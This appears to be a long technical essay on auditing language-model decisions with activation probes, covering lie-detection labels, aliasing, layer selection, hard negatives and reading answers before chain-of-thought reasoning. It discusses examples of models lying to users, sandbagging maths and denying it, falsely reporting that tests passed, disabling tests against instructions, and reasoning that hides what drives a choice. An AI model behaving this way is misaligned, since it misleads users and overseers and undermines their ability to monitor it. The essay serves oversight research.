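The last row of the table is a reason not to dismiss all self-reports. But Rubin and colleagues chose the conditions partly because the released model answered best under them. When they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar decision cannot tell in advance which of these conditions it resembles.

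A successful probe also doesn't show that the model is withholding something it knows. The probes learned from labelled examples, while the models in the table answered without any. Even before OLMo had been trained, a probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, so the network's architecture and random weights must have carried the trace. Both studies also imposed their changes from outside, and a model may be better or worse at reporting decisions that arise from its normal processing.

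### Three tests for belief

To label a lie, an auditor needs evidence of the model's beliefs that is independent of the model's own account of whether it lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues use three criteria, any one of which is enough. They trained their probes on the FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) dataset, which relies mainly on the first criterion, and their separate tests use the other two.

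The criterion of contextual evidence counts a model as believing a statement if the conversation so far contains clear evidence for it. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests, sees three fail and tells the user that every test passed. The transcript alone shows that the report is false, so the label applies to any competent model that reads it. The same 163,016 labelled transcripts could therefore be collected once and used for every model, but almost none of the probed models had written them. A probe trained on these transcripts detects what happens in a model's activations when a false statement appears in the model's turn, which may differ from what happens when the model decides to make one.

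The criterion also requires that the model accept the evidence. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model may not fully accept an implausible claim in its prompt. If a system prompt says that Paris is in Spain and the model answers "France", applying the criterion mechanically would count the correct answer as a lie.

Neutral elicitation is for conversations that contain no such evidence but do contain some pressure to give a false answer. The researcher removes the pressure, changes as little else as possible and asks again. If the model now gives a different answer with high probability, and no other incentive favours that answer, the new answer counts as its belief. In a test separate from FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter in all ten attempts. They then added a hint about an answer key, which led the model to switch,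 and treated the switched answer as a falsehood.

However, an answer key can both pressure a model to change its answer and give it evidence that the new answer is correct. If the model believes the key, its new answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues raise this objection to deception tests in general, because some prompts appear to change what a model believes instead of making it lie. Cooney and colleagues accept that this may happen with their own role-playing prompts, which they use mainly to compare detectors.

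Hollinsworth and colleagues' test includes a follow-up question that avoids part of the problem: "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" If the model switched, "yes" is false whether it gave in to pressure or was persuaded, because the ten earlier attempts show what it would have said. The label is therefore more reliable for the follow-up than for the original answer, if the model can tell what it would have answered.

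The last criterion, belief instilled by training, applies when a model predicts its training data well and could not have done so without internalising the statement. This is easy to accept for common knowledge, such as Paris being in France, but harder for the organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained to do badly on maths questions in English and to deny this. On new maths questions, these organisms mentioned underperforming in their reasoning 94% of the time on average. Yet when Hollinsworth and colleagues asked one of them about its hidden goal, their probe barely distinguished its supposed lies from honest denials (AUROC 0.63) until they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation.

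Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the context brings the goal up. They support this with activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits another organism of theirs, which promotes a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise customers. On the free tier, this second organism behaves like the original model, and the probe flagged almost none of its denials there. A label based on its training alone would count those denials as lies. But an auditor who drops a label whenever the probe disagrees will never find a decision the probe missed, so the evidence for changing a label has to come from something other than the probe being tested.

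### When two targets have the same labels

Even perfectly accurate labels can leave a probe's target undetermined. Jayabahu's game shows this clearly because it has only four kinds of trial:

| Who asks | True value of the bit | Answer the model is told to give | In a training set of compliant answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

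On trials with an ally, "the bit is 1" and "I was told to say 1" are true in exactly the same cases. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on these trials receives identical labels for both targets and may learn either, or a mixture. Training on more of these trials or testing on held-out ones doesn't help, because only trials with a rival can distinguish the two targets.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to every rival in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, over three training runs. The true value and the prescribed answer are opposites on these trials, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two figures must add up to 1, because swapping the positive and negative labels reverses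 every comparison between a pair of trials. The low score for truth alone therefore does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Training on allies and rivals together, with the true bit as the label, fixes this problem. Probes trained this way scored 1.000 on the same held-out trials. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting which letter the model was about to write.

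Aliasing does not always make a probe learn the wrong target. For the two models that gave every rival the same value, the probes trained only on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. In another test, Jayabahu used a system prompt to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and trained two probes on allies under different wordings of that prompt. Both probes were right on every held-out trial with an ally. On the same trials with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

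Some of the improvement from mixed training may come from more data, since the mixed probes trained on about 700 trials and the others on about 350. The true bit also appears in the prompt, so a probe might be reading a copy of it. Copying seems less likely given a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, although no model lied reliably in that version. The biggest practical obstacle is that mixed training needs labelled examples of deception, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

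Mixed training also leaves other pairs of targets hard to tell apart. The reward-trained Gemma lied to every rival and almost never to an ally, so "the model lies" has nearly the same labels as "the user is a rival". A probe for the decision to lie could succeed by detecting the word "rival" in the prompt. To separate the two targets, an auditor would need trials in which the model lies to an ally or tells a rival the truth.

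The same problem affects probes that learn from pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The label records the instruction, while the auditor wants to know whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the two agree in a share

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of cases, where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. A model that never lies when told to be honest, and lies 80% of the time when told to deceive, gives 90% agreement. Greater obedience makes the labels more accurate, but it also removes the cases that could show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie. At 100% agreement, the two are perfectly aliased.

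Including cases where the targets disagree is sometimes not enough. Lu also computed a direction for correctness that gave equal weight to answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected. On held-out questions from the same subject, this balanced direction still tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones in seven of eight combinations of model and subject. In the notation above, the balanced direction is 2u, and it ranks these right answers above the wrong ones on average only if |u|² is greater than u·v. If u and v point in similar directions and v is much longer, balancing the labels does not remove the influence of self-judgement. Logistic regression might do better because it can tilt away from v, as it did from the unrelated feature in the loan example, but Lu's main experiments used differences of means.

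## Fitting the probe and choosing where to read

After choosing the labels, an auditor can run the model on each example and save its reply. The auditor can then feed the prompt and reply back through the model in one pass to get the activations at every layer and position. These activations match those computed when the model generated the reply, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

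Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, collected activations from reasoning models at nine positions, from just before the reasoning starts to the first token after it ends, and at about every fourth layer. They then fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and position.

### Standardising, fitting and picking a layer

Some of the numbers in an activation vary much more than others, so it helps to standardise them before fitting. The auditor subtracts each number's mean over the training examples and divides by its standard deviation. This matters because of the penalty on large weights. Regularised logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

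total loss + |w|² / (2C),

where the loss for one example is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. A smaller C means a heavier penalty. Suppose two numbers are equally informative, but one varies by about 50 and the other by about 0.5. To move the score equally, the second needs a weight 100 times as large, which costs 10,000 times as much in the penalty. Without standardising, the probe would almost ignore it.

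The means and standard deviations should come from the training examples alone, or the test examples will influence the fit. Han and colleagues centred their activations this way and chose the penalty strength on part of the training data. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) fixed C at 0.1 for all its probes.

The choice of layer needs the same protection. Suppose that none of 16 layers contains any information about the decision, and that the test set has 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Each layer's AUROC will vary by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. If the 16 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation is usually smaller, but an auditor who reports the highest test score may still report a signal that does not exist.

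Nested selection avoids this. The auditor sets the test data aside and divides the training data into, say, five parts, called folds. For each layer, the auditor trains a probe on four folds and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold has been used once for scoring. The auditor then picks the layer with the best average score, fits a new probe for that layer on all the training data, and evaluates it once on the test data. The same procedure can choose C. Mendi and Bent selected their layers using only the training data. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead reports the layer with the highest test score. Each task had 500 test examples. If the two answers were equally common, the AUROC of a useless probe would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.026, which is far too little to explain the paper's best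 results, which are above 0.9.

### Holding out whole groups

Nested selection does not help if the test examples closely resemble the training examples. Suppose an auditor collects 20 requests on each of six topics. The model refuses every request on three topics, including phishing and explosives, and answers every request on the other three, including gardening. For simplicity, let each activation have six numbers, one per topic, with a 1 for the request's topic and 0 for the rest.

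With a random 80/20 split, all six topics will almost certainly appear in the training data. The probe learns a positive weight for each refused topic and a negative one for each answered topic, and its AUROC on the test data is 1. If the auditor instead holds out all phishing and gardening requests, the numbers for those two topics are 0 in every training example, so the penalty keeps their weights at 0. All 40 test requests then get the same score, b, and the AUROC is 0.5, because the probe learned only which of the training topics the model refuses.

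Real activations also encode the topic, though less cleanly. A probe meant to work on new topics should therefore be tested on topics absent from its training data, and the same applies to new prompt templates or tasks. Han and colleagues kept all the activations from one question in the same split, which prevents a probe from relying on features specific to that question but not from relying on its topic.

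Even after grouping, the positive and negative examples may have been produced in different ways. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, a model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The moments that call for speaking come from scenarios written for that purpose, while many of the silent ones come from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could separate these two sources without detecting any decision. Mendi and Bent therefore repeated the analysis within each type of scenario, where the conversations are more alike. In that analysis, the probe did little better before the model began to reason than a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

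Esakkiraja and colleagues probed models that were deciding whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. They used stratified folds, which keep the share of positive examples equal across folds but do not keep similar requests together. One of their two benchmarks includes prompts that list no tools, and the other combines a set of prompts whose tools fit the request with a set whose tools do not. A probe could predict some of the decisions by recognising these kinds of prompt. The published scores are not enough to tell how many, but a grouped split and a text-only classifier would help to measure this.

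### Hard negatives

The most useful negative examples resemble the positives in everything except the decision. Suppose an auditor wants to detect when a coding agent decides to disable a failing test against instructions. If the training data contain no harmless case of disabling a test, the probe can succeed by detecting the action alone. A hard negative is the same action where it is permitted, such as when the user has asked the agent to remove an outdated test.

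In a toy version, the activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent disables the test, and the second is 1 if its instructions forbid this. Without hard negatives, the widest gap between the classes is along the first number, and unpenalised logistic regression moves towards w = (2, 0) and b = −1. With hard negatives, it moves towards w = (2, 2) and b = −3.

| Agent's action | Instructions | Score without hard negatives | Score with hard negatives |
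|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the test | Forbid it | 1 | 1 |
| Disables the test | Permit it | 1 | −1 |
| Leaves the test | Forbid it | −1 | −1 |
| Leaves the test | Permit it | −1 | −3 |

The probe trained without hard negatives gives a permitted action the same score as a forbidden one, so every such case becomes a false alarm. Its test score would not show this if the test data also lacked hard negatives. The third row matters too, because if every example with a prohibition were also a violation, the probe could learn to detect the prohibition instead of the violation.

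### How many positive examples

Positive examples of a hidden decision may be very scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had. One task, detecting spam emails, had 1,750 negatives. The other had 340 and used MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Their linear probes weighted the classes equally, so with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted 350 times as much as a negative.

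The extra negatives helped when positives were scarcest. The table shows the average gain over balanced training for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| MASK | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
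| MASK | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Negatives may help because they let the probe learn how activations vary for unrelated reasons, as the second number did in the loan example. The benefit did not carry over well to spam text messages, which were absent from training. With 1 to 10 positives, AUROC on these messages rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling it with real spam. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance got worse, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

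The paper's title is more optimistic than these results warrant. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so the gains don't establish how many positives a probe needs to detect a hidden decision. The test sets also held as many positives as negatives, which an auditor with five confirmed cases could not arrange. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their main settings in advance because they had too few positives to spare any for tuning. The source of the positives also matters, because ten transcripts of one incident form a single group, and holding that group out leaves no positives to train on.

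### Reading an answer before the reasoning

The token position determines what a successful probe can show. A probe that reads the last token before the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may find an answer already present that the reasoning only appears to work out.

Cox and colleagues probed five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They took the activation at that final colon and used the difference of class means to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. They randomized the order of the options and labeled each answer "yes" or "no", so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

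| Task | AUROC before reasoning, across five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They tracked the models' wrong answers as well as the correct ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988.

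Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes did worst on Logical Deduction because models work out those answers while they reason. The averages support this only weakly, since reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding, where the probes did better. Within Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. When Cox and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's reasoning with an ellipsis, only 2% of a sample of its correct answers changed. The prompt seems to have largely determined those answers, even though the probe at the colon predicted them poorly. The model may compute them only when it has to write them, or it may hold them in a form that this probe misses.

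A probe's early reading may also not reflect a settled decision. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their correct answers on Anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect. The probe directions were closest to general words such as "impossible", which suggests that the probes detected a judgement about the sentence as much as a choice of reply.

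Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affected the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model writes. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier abstract of the work, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso reported that this flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. The 2026 version reports only that it "often" did. Their comparison with random directions is more informative than either wording. Random directions of the same length as the probe's, and at right angles to it, also flipped answers, but the rate levelled off around 50% as strong steering reduced the models to guessing. The probe direction flipped answers more often than the random ones in every case, most clearly in the larger models.

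Steering added the direction at every token after the prompt, including where the model wrote its answer, so some answers may have flipped because steering acted directly on the answer word. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, steering had a negligible effect even on Anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9.

### Reading a tool call before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues found an equally early signal for tool calls in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. A probe applied just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. Its predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

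The probe's AUROC was lower at a point about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, but it could also come from the choice of token position. Just before the reasoning and at its end, every example has the same kind of token. At the 5% point, one example may have a comma and another the name of a tool. This variation makes it harder for a single set of probe weights to classify the examples, even if the model's disposition has not changed.

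To steer the models, they computed the mean difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not. They added it to push towards a call and subtracted it to push away from one, testing each on 100 held-out examples per benchmark. They report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. A direction for an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, flipped no decisions.

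The reasoning often changed to fit the imposed choice. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume set to 100 and called the tool. Two judge models independently classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases where Qwen3-4B switched to a tool call, and 53 of these involved invented facts or intentions. An auditor who read only that reasoning would see a justification for the call but no sign that steering had caused it.

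### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions in the same four-option format. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier questions came from MMLU and mostly require recall, while the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Probes that read only one token did little better than guessing on MMLU. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports that their accuracy was at most 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine the weighted scores. The best of these reached 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning.

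On MMLU, the attention probes predicted the final answer well from the start. So did forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose. A monitor model that read the same partial reasoning took much longer to identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Training the probes on MMLU might not fully explain their poor start on GPQA-Diamond, because forced answering needs no training and also began near chance.

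Boppana and colleagues also compared how the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose during the reasoning. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so GPT-OSS's written reasoning lagged behind the probe even on hard questions. Part of the early gap arises because the monitor's instructions let it answer "N/A" when the text had not yet indicated a choice. The researchers did not steer the models.

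Results also varied with model size. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, a probe could read the largest model's answers to MMLU questions early on, while the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance. Across nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that internal commitment to an answer coincided with the answer's appearance in the text on 61.9% of steps on average.

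### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent found almost the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B. Before the model reasoned about whether to join the conversation, a probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the prompt's words. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, and was 0.976 at the end.

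A probe could read the type of situation much earlier. Each conversation contained one of five types of gap, such as a factual error that needed correcting or a term that needed defining. Before the reasoning began, a probe identified the type with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for guessing and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.335. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model first represents the type of situation and then works out what to do. The type is a property of the input, so the early probe detects something closer to a judgement than a plan. An auditor who mistook it for a decision to speak would raise a false alarm whenever the model recognised a gap but stayed silent.

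The low scores partway through are weaker evidence than the one at the start. Mendi and Bent used single-token probes, which failed in Boppana and colleagues' experiment while attention probes succeeded on the same reasoning, so they could have missed a plan that had formed by the halfway point. The high score at the end is hard to interpret because the model is about to write its choice. The probe may be detecting the next word, and the reasoning may already have stated the choice.

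Mendi and Bent altered the model's reasoning but did not steer the model. Cutting the reasoning short changed many choices, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler of equal length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the choices back towards the originals, so the content of the reasoning had a modest effect.

### Why the timing differs

No experiment has tested why tool calls were readable early but the choice to speak was not, so any explanation is an interpretation. Difficulty probably contributes. Boppana and colleagues' comparison is the most direct support for this, since the models and answer format stayed the same. Han and colleagues' results on synthetic puzzles are also consistent with it. A probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing, although Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7%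 of the puzzles after writing out its reasoning.

Deciding whether to speak also seems hard for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. With reasoning off, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Mendi and Bent then fine-tuned a copy to choose without reasoning. A probe at the same point in the prompt predicted this copy's choice with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe can therefore read a decision at that position if the model has learned to make one there, although fine-tuning may have changed more than how hard the choice is.

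The format of the prompt may matter as much. A tool-calling prompt lists the available tools, so the model can often decide by matching the request against the list. Cox and colleagues' prompts included four worked examples in a consistent pattern, which may have prepared the model to assess the new question before the colon. A conversation has no such list, and the model has to weigh the gap against the drawbacks of speaking to decide whether to interrupt.

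Mendi and Bent provide some direct evidence that format matters. Their main results come from contexts cut down to three lines. On complete conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond what the words of the prompt revealed, but a probe trained on the short contexts scored near chance. But the complete conversations also contained more information, so format was not the only difference.

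The type of model cannot be the whole explanation. On three of their four tasks, Cox and colleagues found GPT-OSS-20B's answers much harder to read before the reasoning than the chat models' answers, but Esakkiraja and colleagues could read the same model's tool calls early in both of their benchmarks. An experiment that separated the effect of difficulty from that of format would have to test one model on one kind of decision, with easy and hard cases in each of several prompt formats. Until someone runs it, an auditor who can read a decision early in one task should not assume that the same position will work in another.

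## Checking whether the probe reveals more than the output

A probe can work on new topics, templates and tasks and still give an auditor no information beyond what the output already shows. Suppose a probe predicts, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a model internally classifies a proof as invalid. If the model also outputs "invalid" in the cases that the probe flags, the probe is unnecessary. Even if the model always outputs "valid", it may give "valid" a slightly lower probability when the proof is bad, and anyone who can see its output probabilities could detect that without reading its activations.

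### Three levels of access

An auditor may have access to the model's written answer, its logit margin, or its hidden state (its activations). When the model has to choose between YES and NO, the final activation determines the margin, and the margin's sign gives the answer. Neither step can add information about the case, so an ideal observer would do at least as well with the activation as with the margin, and at least as well with the margin as with the answer.

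Villuri and colleagues compare the written answer, the margin and the probe, in that order, to find where information gets lost. If the margin separates two kinds of case much better than the written answer does, information is lost at the threshold between YES and NO. If a probe does much better than the margin, the activations contain information that the margin leaves out.

Many commercial interfaces give auditors the scores of the 20 most likely tokens, which can reveal more than the margin. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that accept images and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly revealed things that affect the answer, such as noise in the picture. Probes given more of the top logits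 could also recover details that weren't part of the question, such as the size and material of a blue sphere. Before claiming that only the activations contain a decision, an auditor should therefore also train a classifier on whatever logits are available.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues took 600 short logical arguments, made from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas, and paired each true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. In each trial, the model saw the premises and one conclusion and had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered YES in all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its written answers were useless for telling true conclusions from false ones.

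A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 when trained on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested on the remaining one, with each structure held out in turn. But the model's own margin, which needs no training, reached 0.887.

A toy example shows how a model can rank cases well and still give the same answer every time. Suppose it judges five conclusions:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 4.25 |
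|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.5 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 4.0 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Valid | 3.5 | YES | NO (wrong) |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The margin correctly orders five of the six pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, for an AUROC of 0.83. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES to all five conclusions and gets three right. The margins average 4 and have a standard deviation of 1, so their mean is 4 standard deviations above the threshold, a distance called the threshold offset. Moving the threshold to 4.25 gives four correct answers without changing any of the margins.

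Someone who sees only the written answers could recover some of this ranking by sampling. At a margin of 2.5, the model gives NO a probability of 7.6%, and at 5.5 only 0.4%. A hundred sampled answers would therefore contain about eight NOs in the first case and probably none in the second.

In the real experiment, the offset was 4.6 standard deviations and all 1,200 margins were positive. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold, about 2.93, on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

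The same ranking explains why accuracy did not rise further. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would be right 80.5% of the time and the AUROC would be 0.888, both very close to the measured values. Access to the activations provided a wider separation, with the groups 2.28 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction.

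The version of the model from before instruction training already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, which suggests that the offset did not come only from training that taught the model to agree with people. The offset also depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using answer words with a natural meaning. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's AUROC changed much less. Adding four worked examples to the original prompt reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 81%, roughly the same as with the fitted threshold.

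An auditor can't always repair the threshold this easily. A threshold fitted for one phrasing worked less well for another, especially when their offsets differed. Villuri and colleagues also got 81.0% without fitting anything by setting the threshold at the median margin, but this worked because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. An auditor who used the median to look for 10 hidden decisions among 1,000 cases would flag about 500 cases.

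### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues define three regimes for cases where the written answer is uninformative. An auditor can tell the regimes apart by measuring the AUROC of the margin and of a probe on the same held-out cases.

In the miscalibrated regime, the margin ranks the cases well, but an offset puts them on one side of the threshold. A new threshold recovers most of the information. In the concealed regime, the probe ranks the cases well, but the margin is no better than guessing. No threshold on the margin can help, so the auditor needs the activations. "Concealed" means only that the direction the model uses for its answer doesn't capture the information, not that there is any intention to hide it. In the absent regime, neither the margin nor the probe ranks the cases well.

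The table shows where several of Villuri and colleagues' results fall. The larger models are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the maze task is a second test with the same small model.

| Model and task | Written answers | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, logic | Always YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B, logic | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B, logic | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
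| 0.6B, maze with 2–3 moves | Always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 0.6B, maze with 4–6 moves | Always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The small model's logic results mostly reflect miscalibration. The probe still outperforms the margin by 0.076, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.096, so a little of the information is concealed. In the larger models the difference shrinks to about 0.01, but the probe can still be useful in individual cases. On the 82 trials the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures gave the correct verdict 63.4% of the time.

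The 8B model did worse than the 4B model for a different reason. It wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as errors. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2%. An auditor should therefore check whether the model gave a usable answer before concluding that its output lacks the information.

The maze task checks that the method doesn't find hidden information everywhere, which would make it useless. An ant starts at the origin and makes moves such as "3 units left" or "2 units up", and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of moves, shuffled so that no path keeps its own endpoint. True and false positions therefore look exactly alike, and a probe that sees only the stated position scores 0.500.

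On the longer paths, the small model seems unable to keep track of the ant. Both AUROCs are only slightly above 0.5, so by this method there is almost nothing to recover. On the shorter paths, where the model can partly work out the answer, the probe's AUROC is 0.704 and the margin's is only 0.587. This is the closest of the five cases to concealment, although the signal is weak. An "absent" result means only that a linear probe can't read the information, as the modular division example showed.

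The regimes leave out a case that Villuri and colleagues found, in which the output margin ranks the answers in reverse. In some prompts, they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, so that the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03. Concealment would produce 0.5, whereas reversing this margin would give 0.97. Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, but an auditor with a few labelled cases can detect the reversal without activations.

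### What the text gives away

Like the margin, the text itself may predict the answer without a probe, since a false conclusion may simply sound strange. Villuri and colleagues measured this by removing the premises from the logic prompts. Without the premises, nobody can check whether a conclusion follows, yet a probe on the same model still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. On negated conclusions, it reached 0.933 without the premises.

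The best evidence that the model compares conclusions with their premises comes from false conclusions that use the same words in different roles, such as "the author thanked the editor" instead of "the editor thanked the author". On these cases, the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises but fell to 0.592 without them. A cruder text baseline would have understated how much the conclusions alone reveal. Counting the words that the conclusion shares with the premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642.

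Text matters even more when the model writes freely. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. Two other language models labeled the conclusions and agreed on nearly all of them. The probes seemed to predict correctness, but so did a classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. On new structures, under a strict standard of correctness, the 4B model's probe reached an AUROC of 0.818 and the ten features reached 0.947. These models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is visible in the answer itself.

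Poor labels can create the same illusion. Villuri and colleagues also labelled the answers with a common shortcut that counts an answer as correct if it shares enough keywords with the reference answer. This label depends partly on length and wording, so any classifier that detects them will seem to detect correctness. With these labels, the probe reached 0.856 on new structures and the ten features reached 0.870. Testing on new structures doesn't expose the problem, because longer answers match more keywords there too. When the two judge models labelled the answers instead, the share counted as strictly correct dropped from 15.7% to 5.5%.

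A probe that reads the activation before the model starts its answer can't detect features of that answer, but it can detect how hard the question is. At that position, four features of the question, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new structures better than any probe did. A high AUROC therefore can't establish that the activations contained information about correctness beyond what the text reveals, although they may have. For the same reason, a harm monitor needs to outperform a classifier that reads only the request.

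### Vulnerable code

Several other studies report that a probe recovers information missing from the model's answer, but their baselines differ a lot. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) tested whether five code models could recognise security flaws in Python functions. The training data paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version. On held-out projects, the probes were 72% to 77% accurate, compared with 49% to 52% for the models' YES or NO answers.

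That comparison can't distinguish miscalibration from concealment. The probe's threshold is fitted to the data, while the prompted model uses its own. A model that gave every function the same verdict would score 50% even if its margin ranked them perfectly.

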